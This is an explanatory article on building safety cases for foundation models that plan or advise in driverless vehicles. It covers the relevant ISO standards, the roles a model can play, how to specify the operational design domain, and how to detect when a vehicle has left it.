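# Building safety cases for general-purpose foundation models in safety-critical vehicles

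## Safety cases, vehicle safety standards and foundation models

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific operating environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and, more recently, self-driving vehicles. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, without one final use in mind, and then adapted to particular tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind chatbots. Carmakers and robotaxi firms now use models derived from them for driving, where a wrong output can kill someone. A safety case for these models is harder to build than one for earlier vehicle software, because nobody specified in advance everything the models can do.

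The example used throughout is an invented driverless shuttle that carries passengers around a single city at up to 50 km/h. A small model on board proposes the shuttle's trajectory, meaning its path over the next few seconds and its speed along that path. The developers trained this model to imitate a much larger, general-purpose one.

### What a safety case contains

The definition above comes from the UK's Defence Standard 00-56. The word "acceptably" allows for the risk that always remains. Because the definition specifies a use and an environment, each argument covers one deployment, so a case for the shuttle in a city without trams does not hold in a city that has them. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that the argument and evidence should become more detailed as the system becomes more critical, novel or uncertain.

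A case has four basic ingredients. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Context fixes what the words of the claim mean and where it applies. A strategy explains how a large claim breaks down into smaller ones, and evidence (a test report, an analysis, a service record) supports the smallest claims directly. Many engineers draw all this in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation that has its own words for two of the ingredients: a claim is a "goal" and an item of evidence is a "solution". A fragment for the shuttle, written out as text, might run:

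- Goal: the shuttle stops for pedestrians on marked crossings.
- Context: crossings on the approved routes, in daylight, on dry roads, at up to 50 km/h.
- Strategy: argue separately that the shuttle detects the pedestrian, plans to stop, and brakes in time.
- Solution: report on braking tests with dummy pedestrians on a closed track.

A full diagram would place three smaller goals under the strategy, one each for detection, planning and braking, and attach the track report to the braking goal. It would show that no evidence yet supports the detection or planning goals. A reviewer could also challenge the track report, because a dummy does not reproduce how pedestrians may hesitate at the kerb or change their minds halfway across.

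Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. British regulation was then shifting from detailed rules to a goal-based approach, in which the regulator states what the operator must achieve, and the developers and operators, who know the technology best, show how they achieve it. The reason, according to Habli and colleagues, is that prescriptive rules risk lagging behind the state of the art in an industry that changes fast. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways did so after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988. High-rise housing followed most recently, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

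This history does not prove that safety cases work. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted how they can become paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues, who advocate safety cases, acknowledge that industries have adopted them on face validity, without conclusive evidence that they are useful. A regulator therefore learns little from the mere existence of a safety case and has to judge whether its argument withstands a hostile reading.

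### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Much of that argument depends on whether a person can step in when the system errs. The usual scale of driving automation, which comes from the engineering society SAE, runs from Level 0 to Level 5. ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, reproduces it in the standard ISO 21448 as a division of labour between human and machine:

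| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback when something goes wrong | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
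| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Driver assistance means Levels 1 and 2, where a human watches the road the whole time. At Level 3, the user may look away but must take over when the system prompts them. Driverless operation means Levels 4 and 5, where the vehicle must drive without a human watching. The shuttle is Level 4 because it drives without human help but only in one city. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its makers specify for it, such as roads, speeds and weather.

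In driver assistance, a model's error usually leads to a crash only if something else also fails. ISO gives the example of a Level 2 highway assistant that steers along a wrong trajectory. Harm follows only if the driver is inattentive and the driver-monitoring camera fails to detect it. The safety case for such a product therefore has to cover human behavior, particularly whether drivers stay alert when the system is nearly always right.

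Nobody on board the shuttle acts as a fallback driver, so when it cannot finish a trip, the system itself has to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the side of the road. A remote operator may help, and ISO 21448 covers remote assistance that can affect the vehicle's decisions. But at 50 km/h the shuttle travels about 14 metres every second, which leaves the operator little chance of correcting a bad trajectory in time. The newest United Nations regulation on automated driving, UN R185, distinguishes systems that need a fallback driver (Type 1) from those that do not (Type 2), according to *Making Sense of the Standards in AV*, a guide from Foretellix, which sells testing tools for automated vehicles.

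### What the vehicle safety standards cover

The documents in this part are voluntary unless an authority makes them mandatory, but almost every automotive safety case uses their vocabulary and follows their order of work.

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction may be a random hardware failure, such as a memory chip corrupting a value, or a systematic failure, such as a programming mistake present in every vehicle. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) sets out a reference process called the V-model. Developers write specifications from the whole vehicle down to single components, then test from the components back up, checking each level against its specification. They begin with an "item definition", which describes the system under study. They then carry out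 a hazard analysis, whose results include an integrity level that sets how strict the development must be. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) expressly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well the system does its job when nothing is broken. The standard therefore does not cover a camera that works as built but cannot make out a cyclist at dusk. ISO is revising the series, and drafts of the new edition were circulating in 2026.

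ISO 21448 covers cases like that of the cyclist. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These are gaps in a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. An insufficiency causes harm when a triggering condition on the road activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is the system's poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever about that sign and that stretch of road led to the mistake. The standard applies to Levels 1 to 5 and explicitly includes the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms. It excludes cyberattacks and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. Much of the work involves searching for dangerous scenarios that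 the developers have not yet thought of.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to the parts of a vehicle that use AI. It provides a causal model for tracing functional insufficiencies to their origins, and guidance on data, testing and measures during operation. UL's *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article from a testing and certification company, gives an example of such a causal chain. If the specification for a training dataset omits one class of animal, the dataset contains no pictures of it, and the trained model misses or misclassifies that animal on the road. The two older standards still cover hazard analysis. ISO says that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on what would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Each project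 therefore has to construct its own assurance argument, guided by the document's principles.

That leaves many questions about foundation models unanswered. In its published scope statement, ISO says that the document concentrates on machine learning but does not focus on the details of specific AI methods such as deep neural networks, which include foundation models. The statement also excludes the development of AI elements that are not part of the vehicle, although it allows the document to serve as a reference where no other guidance exists. On a plain reading, the exclusion covers the large model that the shuttle's developers imitated, because that model stays in the data centre. The final text may still help a little, since the contents list of a 2024 draft that ISO circulated has annex entries on transfer learning and knowledge distillation, each about a page long or less. More specific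 guidance is at an early stage. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered projects for a multi-part successor, and according to the scope of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, later parts are expected to refine the general requirements for particular AI methods.

UL 4600 is a goal-based standard for combining hazard analysis, test results and other evidence into one safety case for an autonomous product, especially one without a human fallback driver. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on making Level 3 and Level 4 systems safe and demonstrating that they are, from design through testing and after deployment.

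### From a pedestrian detector to a driving model

The animal example fits an older, simpler kind of model, such as a pedestrian detector. The detector takes a camera image and returns boxes, each with a score for how likely it is to contain a person. Its developers choose the task first, then collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and train the model to reproduce the marks. It can miss a pedestrian, report one who is not there or put the box in the wrong place. Because this list of errors is short, a safety engineer can measure how often each one occurs and work out how it affects braking.

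Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* that fixed rules and finite labelled datasets cannot capture all the rare situations in traffic. Foundation models attract developers because their training data covers far more of the world than any driving dataset. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text or internal signals. It can answer questions about a street scene or look for a kind of object outside a predefined list of classes. A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a VLM to also output driving actions or trajectories. Wu and colleagues describe research systems for every part of the driving task, including DriveGPT4, which turns sensor inputs and questions into control signals with explanations.

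A foundation model's breadth allows it to make errors that a narrow object detector cannot. Among the risks of untested integration, Wu and colleagues list ghost objects, misread traffic signs and nonsensical path planning, which result in sudden braking or swerving. A detector can also report a phantom pedestrian, but it cannot misunderstand a police officer's gesture because it does not interpret gestures.

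Several steps separate the general model from the one in the shuttle:

Developers first pretrain the model on a very large collection of text, images or video. They adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts missing or upcoming pieces of the data well. They don't specify what it should learn about pedestrians, for example, so it learns only what helps with prediction.

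Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset that represents the intended task. For driving, this might be recordings from the road, each with the trajectory a good driver took. The model improves at the new task, but developers cannot tell from the fine-tuning data which of its older abilities and habits survive.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher" so that the result can run on the vehicle's computer. The shuttle's developers feed both models the same recorded scenes and adjust the student to minimise the average distance between the two trajectories. A low average can still include a large error in a single scene. If the trajectories differ by 10 centimetres in 9,999 scenes and by 5 metres in one, the average difference is still about 10 centimetres, and the scene with the 5-metre difference may be the one with a child in it. The student also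 copies the teacher's mistakes, because it is trained only to match the teacher.

Quantisation stores a model's parameters at lower precision. A student model with two billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 1 gigabyte at 4 bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so rounding changes most parameters slightly. This usually has little effect on the output, but Wu and colleagues warn that aggressive compression can make a model less robust and easier to attack by flipping individual bits in memory.

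The model that drives the shuttle is thus a quantised copy of a model distilled from a larger one, and only measurement can establish how each step changed its behaviour.

### A specified function and an unspecified model

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 both require engineers to describe what a system is for and then work out how it could go wrong. Under ISO 26262, the item definition comes before the hazard analysis, and engineers assume that the intended function is safe. Under ISO 21448, engineers question that assumption, but the standard still defines "intended functionality" as "specified functionality".

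Developers train a general-purpose model first and then find out what it can do. Habli and colleagues note that much of the literature on AI "capabilities" never defines the word, so they use the definition in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which is the range of tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them. Both have to be measured by experiment. Wu and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Xie and colleagues tested how ready VLMs are for driving. The models were strong at understanding scenes but weak at spatial reasoning and long-range planning. No specification had listed these strengths and weaknesses in advance, and a newer model may have different ones.

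ISO lists "insufficiency of specification" among the causes of hazardous behaviour and recognises that developers may not know about it. For the missing animal, the shuttle's developers can add the class to the specification, collect pictures, retrain and test again. But nobody wrote such a specification for a pretrained model, so they cannot close every gap. They may be unable to establish whether the animal was in the training data or what the model associates with it.

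The safety cases that AI companies and researchers have begun to sketch for general-purpose models address whether a model poses a danger to society, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. They do not consider any particular deployment, so a model that passes every such test could still be unsafe in a vehicle, for example because it misjudges the speed of a cyclist.

This difficulty is limited to the model, however, because ISO defines the intended functionality at the level of the vehicle. At that level the shuttle is ordinary. It carries people along known streets, obeys the traffic rules and avoids collisions, and its developers can specify all of that without knowing everything the model learned in pretraining. They still lack a specification of the model as a component. To write one, they have to decide which inputs the model receives, which outputs the vehicle accepts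 from it and which of its abilities the shuttle relies on.

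## Defining the model's role and its operational design domain

The shuttle's developers can write the missing specification by defining the model's role (what it may do in the vehicle) and then its operational design domain, or ODD (the conditions in which it may do it). They need both before they can work out how a wrong output could cause harm.

### What each role obliges the developers to prove

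A model that never leaves the data centre can still affect safety. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* lists several offline uses for Alpamayo 2 Super, the company's large driving model. It can label recordings, pick out interesting scenes, and evaluate and teach the smaller models that run in cars. Because the model does not steer a moving vehicle in any of these uses, developers have to show that its errors do not carry over into what it helps produce, such as training labels, test sets and student models. When NVIDIA compared the model's labels with those of experts on 8,000 video clips, a judge model scored their similarity at 0.652, against 0.450 for a general-purpose model of about the same size. A developer who trains on such labels still has to find out which of their differences from the experts' labels matter for safety.

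An adviser runs in the vehicle and flags unusual scenes, while other software plans the trajectory. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, Waymo's description of its own system, gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes may be physically clear, but a VLM can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn around or take another route. How much the developers have to prove depends on how the rest of the safety case relies on the adviser. If the car is acceptably safe without it, they only need to show that a flag never makes the car less safe, for instance by making it turn around on a busy road after mistaking a red awning for fire. If they argue that the car avoids burning vehicles because the adviser flags them, then a missed fire is a hazard, so they have to measure the miss rate and show that the flag comes early enough. If a flag takes two seconds, a car at 50 km/h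 travels 28 metres before receiving it.

A planner proposes the trajectory itself. Alpamayo 2 Super, for example, returns 64 points at 0.1-second intervals, covering the next 6.4 seconds (model card, NVIDIA, *Alpamayo 2 Super*, 2026). The developers have to show that such trajectories are safe throughout the ODD or that something else catches any unsafe ones. Planning is the most demanding of the four roles, partly because developers cannot tell from a trajectory alone where a mistake arose. If the path runs too close to a cyclist, the model may have overlooked the cyclist, misjudged their speed or left too little room. Alpamayo 2 Super also writes out its reasoning, which NVIDIA recommends using to diagnose failures. But a separate part of the model computes the trajectory from internal signals, so a sensible explanation does not prove that the path is safe.

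A model acting as an interpreter turns passengers' words into requests. Passengers in Waymo's Ojai vehicles can talk to a version of Google's Gemini, which can pass on a request to pull over but does not otherwise control the vehicle's movement or route and has no access to real-time driving data, according to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026). For this role, developers have to prove that no sentence, however garbled or malicious, can produce more than a request from a short list. They also have to show that the driving system decides whether and where to comply, since a passenger may ask to stop in the middle of a junction.

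An assistant's instructions are weak evidence that it cannot control the vehicle. A prompt for the Waymo assistant, which the website wongmjane published before the launch, includes the line "You are the conversational assistant, not the driver." A language model may not follow such an instruction, so the safety case should rest instead on the absence of any connection through which the model could steer.

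A model's role can also change from interpreter to planner. When Drive Tesla Canada published *Tesla to Let Drivers Give Verbal FSD Instructions, Musk Confirms*, the Grok assistant in Tesla's cars could set destinations and add stops but could not influence lane choice, braking or parking. The article reports that Tesla plans to let drivers give spoken instructions that change how the car drives. If the system then misunderstood "stop after the crossing" as "stop on the crossing", Tesla would have to count the mistake as a planning error.

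Whether a model performs well enough depends on its role. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs can recognise the conditions that an ODD mentions. They collected 2,320 images of 232 conditions, from types of road marking to hail, and asked four models to name the conditions. The best model identified the labelled condition in 73% of the images. The researchers, several of whom work at Volkswagen, judged this insufficient for a sensor on board, where a miss could let the system drive in unsafe conditions. They considered it usable for checking routes in advance, because people can catch some of the misses. The leading models in the test, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, and newer ones would probably do better, but a model on board would still need a much lower miss rate than one used to check routes in advance.

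### How current systems combine the roles

Waymo's foundation model processes the scene in two parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data for fast reactions. A driving VLM, trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on Waymo's driving data, handles rare and complicated scenes. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. Waymo describes the VLM's warning about the fire as a signal to the driving system, which suggests an advisory role. But the VLM's output also feeds the decoder that plans the path, so before treating that output as advisory, Waymo would have to show that the decoder still plans safely when it is wrong or missing.

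Waymo adapts its full model into large teacher models for driving, simulation and evaluation. The full model is too big for the car, so Waymo distils the driving teacher into a smaller student with a similar structure. A separate onboard validation layer checks the student's trajectories. Waymo told Reuters that "end-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale", according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). An end-to-end model learns the whole process of turning sensor data into driving decisions, and Waymo supplements its own with maps and hand-written rules.

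Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters. About 32 billion are in a vision-language model that interprets the scene, and about 2 billion are in an "action expert" that produces the trajectory. In NVIDIA's tests, the model used more than 70 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre chip. According to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), NVIDIA's Matt Cragun said at an industry conference in September 2026 that distillation and quantisation reduce the model to about 2 billion parameters for the car.

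The model in the car is a new student model, separate from the action expert, although the two are about the same size. NVIDIA's published scores are for its teacher model. In the car, an arbitration layer chooses between the reasoning model's trajectory and one from conventional software.

Those scores also show why evidence has to fit the model's role. On LingoQA, a test of questions about driving scenes, NVIDIA measured 79.2 points for Alpamayo 2 Super and 74.2 for its predecessor. On 1,434 difficult recordings, it also measured how far the closest of six predicted trajectories lay from the path the recorded car took. The average distance was 0.911 metres for the new model and 0.916 metres for the old one. The new model was clearly better at answering questions but barely better at predicting paths. A developer who wants an adviser may care about the first result, but the second is more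 relevant to the shuttle because it needs a planner.

Wayve, a London company that licenses its system to carmakers, uses its end-to-end model as the planner. The model also produces a "safety map" of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths through it. Wayve's engineers argue that hand-written rules become brittle in situations nobody foresaw. Nissan plans to put the system in a van in Japan by March 2028. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters, according to Claims Journal, that the system is the "most advanced" but "difficult to peer into". Because a customer like Nissan can infer little from the design, it has to base more of its safety case on observed behaviour.

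Tesla also uses an end-to-end model as a planner, with cameras as the only sensors that watch the road. According to Teslarati, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, lists the model's inputs as camera images, navigation maps and data on the car's motion. The product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), remains a Level 2 system, as TechSpot notes, so the driver is responsible throughout. The owner's manual section *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that drivers may have to intervene in numerous situations and introduces its examples with "include (but are not limited to)". An open-ended list is tolerable while a driver is watching, because the driver is supposed to handle any situation it omits. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla promises unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027. The model's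 role would stay the same, but Tesla could no longer rely on the driver to handle situations missing from the list.

### The shuttle's role statement

The shuttle's developers use their large general-purpose model as an offline tool and the small one as a planner. For the small model, they write:

- Inputs: images from six cameras, the shuttle's own motion over the last two seconds, and one route command from a fixed list, such as "turn left at the next junction".
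- Output: one trajectory for the next six seconds, renewed ten times a second.
- Abilities the shuttle relies on: keeping to the lane, giving way, keeping a safe distance, and slowing or stopping for people, vehicles and obstacles.
- Excluded tasks: choosing the route, operating the doors, interpreting passengers' speech, and judging whether the shuttle is inside its ODD.

Passengers use buttons, so the shuttle needs no interpreter. A separate checker examines each trajectory before it can affect the steering or brakes.

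This statement limits the model to a finite set of connections. The developers no longer have to consider what the model would write if a passenger asked it to ignore a red light, because passengers cannot send it text. But the cameras can still capture text, and if the small model inherited some ability to read, a slogan on the back of a bus might influence the trajectory even though no one listed reading among its tasks. So although the developers can restrict the model's inputs and outputs by design, they have to test how it processes those inputs.

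### Specifying the ODD

ISO 34503, the international standard for describing an ODD, arranges the conditions as a tree with three main branches, which are scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light), and dynamic elements (such as other road users). Each branch divides into finer attributes. OpenODD, a format from the industry association ASAM, has a similar structure that both people and computers can read, according to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025). Developers can use a machine-readable ODD to check automatically whether a recorded scene falls inside it.

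A short version for the shuttle might be:

| Attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD | How the shuttle can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Approved routes with limits up to 50 km/h and no tram tracks | All other roads, including diversions | Positioning and a stored map |
| Light | Daylight, or darkness with street lighting | Unlit streets after dark | Clock and light sensor |
| Weather | Dry, or rain up to 5 mm per hour, with at least 100 m visibility | Heavier rain, snow, ice, fog, flooding | Rain sensor, thermometer, weather service, cameras |
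| Road users | Adults, children, wheelchair users, cyclists, scooter riders, motor vehicles | Crowds filling the road | Object detectors |
| Traffic control | Signs, signals and road markings | A police officer directing traffic by hand | Object detectors, notice from the city |

The hard part of defining an operational design domain (ODD) is choosing the level of detail. In one example from *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), the ODD for an autonomous shuttle bus needs separate entries for children and adults, because "people" hides differences between them that affect safety. For an indoor robot, "door" is too coarse because lidar may fail to detect a translucent one. Too much detail is also a problem. Ten attributes with four possible values each give more than a million combinations, too many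 for any team to examine one by one.

Some boundaries are also vague. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow. As the temperature falls, rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and the robot cannot tell when it has left its ODD. Developers can replace vague terms with measurable limits, as the shuttle's table does for rain, but they then have to justify those limits. For example, a limit of 5 mm per hour is too high if the cameras already miss pedestrians at 3 mm per hour.

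### From the ODD to the model's input space

The ODD describes streets and weather, but the model receives numerical data from cameras. ISO/PAS 8800, the standard for AI in road vehicles, addresses this difference by having developers define the AI system's input space. Hawkins (2025) applies this process to a road-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* and divides the input space in two. The semantic input space covers what the inputs can depict, and he specifies it as an ODD using the structure of ISO 34503. The syntactic input space covers the form of the data, such as image size and resolution.

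Two inputs can have the same meaning but a different form. Suppose the shuttle's operator replaces a camera with one that has a wider lens. The streets have not changed, so the semantic input space is the same, but every pedestrian now appears smaller in the image. In Hawkins, a pre-processing step before the detector can reject images that are too dark or noisy and trigger a safe state for the vehicle. The shuttle's developers can do the same for a failed camera or a late frame. These checks are comparatively easy because a simple program can measure the relevant properties of the data.

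For a foundation model, the syntactic input space depends heavily on the role. Alpamayo 2 Super accepts images, text and the car's recent motion. In the example programs that NVIDIA has validated, the model uses six cameras for most tasks, but the set includes a rear telephoto camera when it answers questions and a front telephoto camera when it plans trajectories. Test results from one set would not automatically apply to the other. The shuttle's role statement excludes free text, which no one could have tested exhaustively.

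The standard also requires the model's developers to report back to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle if the model meets its safety requirements in only part of the input space. Suppose tests show that the small model brakes late for wheelchair users at night. The vehicle engineers can retrain the model, add a detector, lower the night-time speed or remove night driving from the ODD. The ODD can therefore change until testing ends, and Hawkins expects developers to refine it as they learn which features of the environment affect the model's output.

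### Safe inside the ODD and safe when leaving it

SACE, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, divides the safety argument mainly by the ODD. Its top claim is that the autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. This is supported by the claims that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains so outside that context. The context includes the ODD, the tasks the system performs autonomously and the scenarios it may meet. The method assumes a definition of "sufficiently safe", so the shuttle's developers have to agree on one separately.

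Under the first claim, the developers argue that they have found and dealt with the hazardous scenarios inside the ODD. They need a separate argument that the ODD itself is complete and correct. Otherwise, if they forgot to include children in the ODD, they could prove the shuttle safe within it without considering children at all.

The second claim is necessary because no vehicle can guarantee that it will stay in its ODD. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a flash flood, which a car cannot anticipate or avoid. A vehicle can also leave its ODD because it recognises the boundary late, fails to recognise it or has no one to hand over to. The most dangerous state is when the vehicle is outside its ODD and still driving itself. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that has left its ODD unnoticed and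 can still drive but can no longer carry out a safe stop. If a fault then occurs, a safe outcome may be "a matter of luck".

For each kind of exit from the operational design domain, the developers define a response that minimises risk. Some machines can return to their domain, as a submersible that has gone too deep can by rising, but the shuttle cannot control the rain. Handing over to a person is also risky, because Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. At full speed, the shuttle would travel almost 500 metres in that time. Stopping can also be unsafe. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues, who showed that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stops affect safety after a fault. The review also describes systems that reduce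 what the vehicle does as it nears a limit. For example, the shuttle could slow to 30 km/h when rain approaches 5 mm per hour and, if the rain gets heavier, stop in a bay instead of in the lane.

### Narrow ODDs and open-ended models

Developers often answer worries about general-purpose models by saying that, whatever the model can do, the vehicle has a small ODD and only has to drive a few streets. This is largely true. The shuttle will never join a motorway or meet a tram on its routes, so its developers need no evidence about either. They can also record every crossing in every season and test the model on all of them, which a company that wants to drive anywhere cannot do.

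Even a small area can present many different situations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that developers cannot list every scenario in an open environment such as an urban street. At a single school crossing, for example, the children may be dressed for a carnival or pushing a sofa. The ODD also restricts only what the model sees, not how it reacts, and a general-purpose model may have learned many associations that the developers would never think to test.

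*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes a diagram that shows the ODD and the part of it that the trained model represents well as two imperfectly overlapping regions. Some legitimate conditions therefore lie outside the model's competence, and there are also gaps inside the region it covers. In one example, developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, but the resulting model had not learned one traffic sign that was in the ODD.

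A narrow ODD therefore makes the shuttle's ordinary driving testable but leaves the rare cases unresolved. Tighter limits also mean that the vehicle reaches them more often. If the developers lower the rain limit from 5 to 2 mm per hour, the model operates in easier weather, but the shuttle has to interrupt more trips. Each interruption carries some risk, and false alarms add more. Ünal and colleagues warn that an unnecessary fallback in dense traffic is itself a safety hazard. Developers should narrow the ODD where the model is measurably weak and count the extra stops as part of the risk.

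### Broad pretraining and new cities

Advocates of foundation models draw the opposite conclusion from this breadth, arguing that a model trained on a very wide range of places should need less preparation for a new one. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, expects the company to enter new markets quickly because it does not have to map the roads or write code for local quirks. According to Claims Journal, Wayve says it has successfully tested its system in hundreds of cities without that preparation. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 2 Super on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video, and the model card lists its "deployment geography" as "global".

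Successful driving in hundreds of cities is good evidence that a system's skill transfers, because a system that had only memorised its home streets would fail quickly elsewhere. But a safety case has to show how rarely the system fails in a city, which a successful test drive does not establish. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop and deploy, but he would not say that either approach is safer. The word "global" on NVIDIA's model card also adds little, because it specifies no road type, speed or weather, and NVIDIA calls for further testing with data from the particular use.

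Pretrained models are also likely to make more errors on features that differ between cities. Ünal and colleagues tested the same four VLMs on a standard collection of street scenes with broad categories such as roads, buildings and common signs. The models found 91% to 98% of the objects, but recognised only 45% to 73% on the researchers' own, more detailed set of conditions. The tasks were not identical, but the researchers attribute the difference mainly to how common the categories are in training data. Roads look much the same in Lisbon and Leeds, so a pretrained model will probably handle them, but it is more likely to get rarer things wrong, such as a local rule for passing a stopped school bus or an unusual temporary marking.

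Suppose the shuttle's operator wants to expand to a second city. Broad pretraining gives the developers reason to hope that most of the old evidence will carry over. They can list the differences, such as tram tracks, steeper hills or signs in another language, and test those first. They still have to run enough general tests to find differences missing from the list. Pretraining may shorten this work, but it does not justify changing the ODD before the work is done.

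### Human categories and the model's limits

People write ODDs using everyday driving categories, such as rain, night and junction, but a model may fail in conditions that these categories don't capture. The shuttle's model might handle heavy rain and darkness well but misplace the kerb when low sun shines on wet asphalt between parked white vans. Each of those conditions is inside the ODD, but no entry in the table describes the combination, so nothing in the ODD would make the shuttle slow down.

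Narrow detectors have this problem too, but it is harder with a foundation model because its developers know less about the data it learned its categories from. The iterative process in ISO/PAS 8800 encourages them to add an entry to the ODD for low sun on wet roads, but they can do this only after testing has revealed the failure.

Engineers can also derive the ODD from data, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes. They can treat each condition as an axis in a multidimensional space and draw a boundary around the region that their data supports. Simple shapes with flat sides are easy to handle but cannot represent every relationship between conditions. For example, the required height of the sun may rise along a curve as the road gets wetter. The boundary may also be difficult to explain to a city official who wants to know when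 the shuttle will run. The developers can keep the readable table for the public and use a tighter, data-based boundary inside it for the vehicle. That boundary still reflects only the conditions they thought to record.

### Noticing an exit

A vehicle can respond to leaving its ODD only if it detects that it has left. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out the argument for this in GSN for automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs. The top claim is that a truck does not cause unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. To support this claim, the developers must show that the truck measures the relevant conditions correctly, recognises from those measurements that it has left the ODD, and then performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. For example, the operator might track how often the truck fails to detect heavy snowfall,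 since each time it does, it keeps driving in conditions in which it has not been shown to be safe.

The shuttle can check some of its conditions with simple sensors. It can detect a diversion from its position and a map, and nightfall from a clock. Where no sensor measures a condition directly, the vehicle may use a substitute. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that treats the fast setting of its automatic wipers as a sign of heavy rain. This is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the ODD's limit, so the car errs on the side of reacting early.

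Even with a good sensor, the shuttle could switch in and out of its ODD several times a minute if the rain varies around the limit, between 4.8 and 5.2 mm per hour. Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for leaving and returning. The shuttle might declare an exit at 4.5 mm per hour and resume normal driving only after the rain has stayed below 4 mm per hour for ten minutes.

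Conditions that require interpretation are much harder to detect. No simple sensor can tell a police officer directing traffic from one waiting for a bus. One approach is out-of-distribution detection, which estimates how much an input differs from the data a model learned from. It can flag unfamiliar inputs that nobody listed in advance, but some of these are harmless, such as a new advertisement on a bus shelter. With a foundation model, the detector is also likely to miss some conditions outside the shuttle's ODD. For example, the model's pretraining data may contain millions of snowy streets, so the detector could fail to flag snow, which is outside the ODD.

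The driving model already interprets the scene, but if it also makes this judgement, a single gap in its knowledge could cause both a dangerous trajectory and a missing alarm. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous trajectory in one scene in 10,000, and a separate monitor misses one in 100 of those scenes. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the model's errors, a dangerous trajectory passes without an alarm about once in a million scenes. If the same gap causes both, the rate can be as high as one in 10,000, the same as with no monitor.

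Asking a model to reconsider its answers does not reliably improve them. When Ünal and colleagues had GPT-4o review its own answers and confirm that the image supported each one, the share of conditions it recognised fell from 40% to 36%. The review may have removed some false answers, though their data could not show this, but it did not recover the conditions the model had missed. Missed conditions are more dangerous than false answers for a vehicle that must detect when it has left its ODD.

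This is why the shuttle's role statement excludes the judgement. A separate monitor makes it, using the map, the clock, the weather sensors and a small detector that the developers trained to recognise police officers and emergency scenes. That detector is also a learned component, and as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* points out, it needs its own training, assurance and ODD. It may also be less independent of the planner than it looks. If the developers used their large general-purpose model to label the detector's training images, both the detector and the planner may miss any uniform that the large model fails to recognise.

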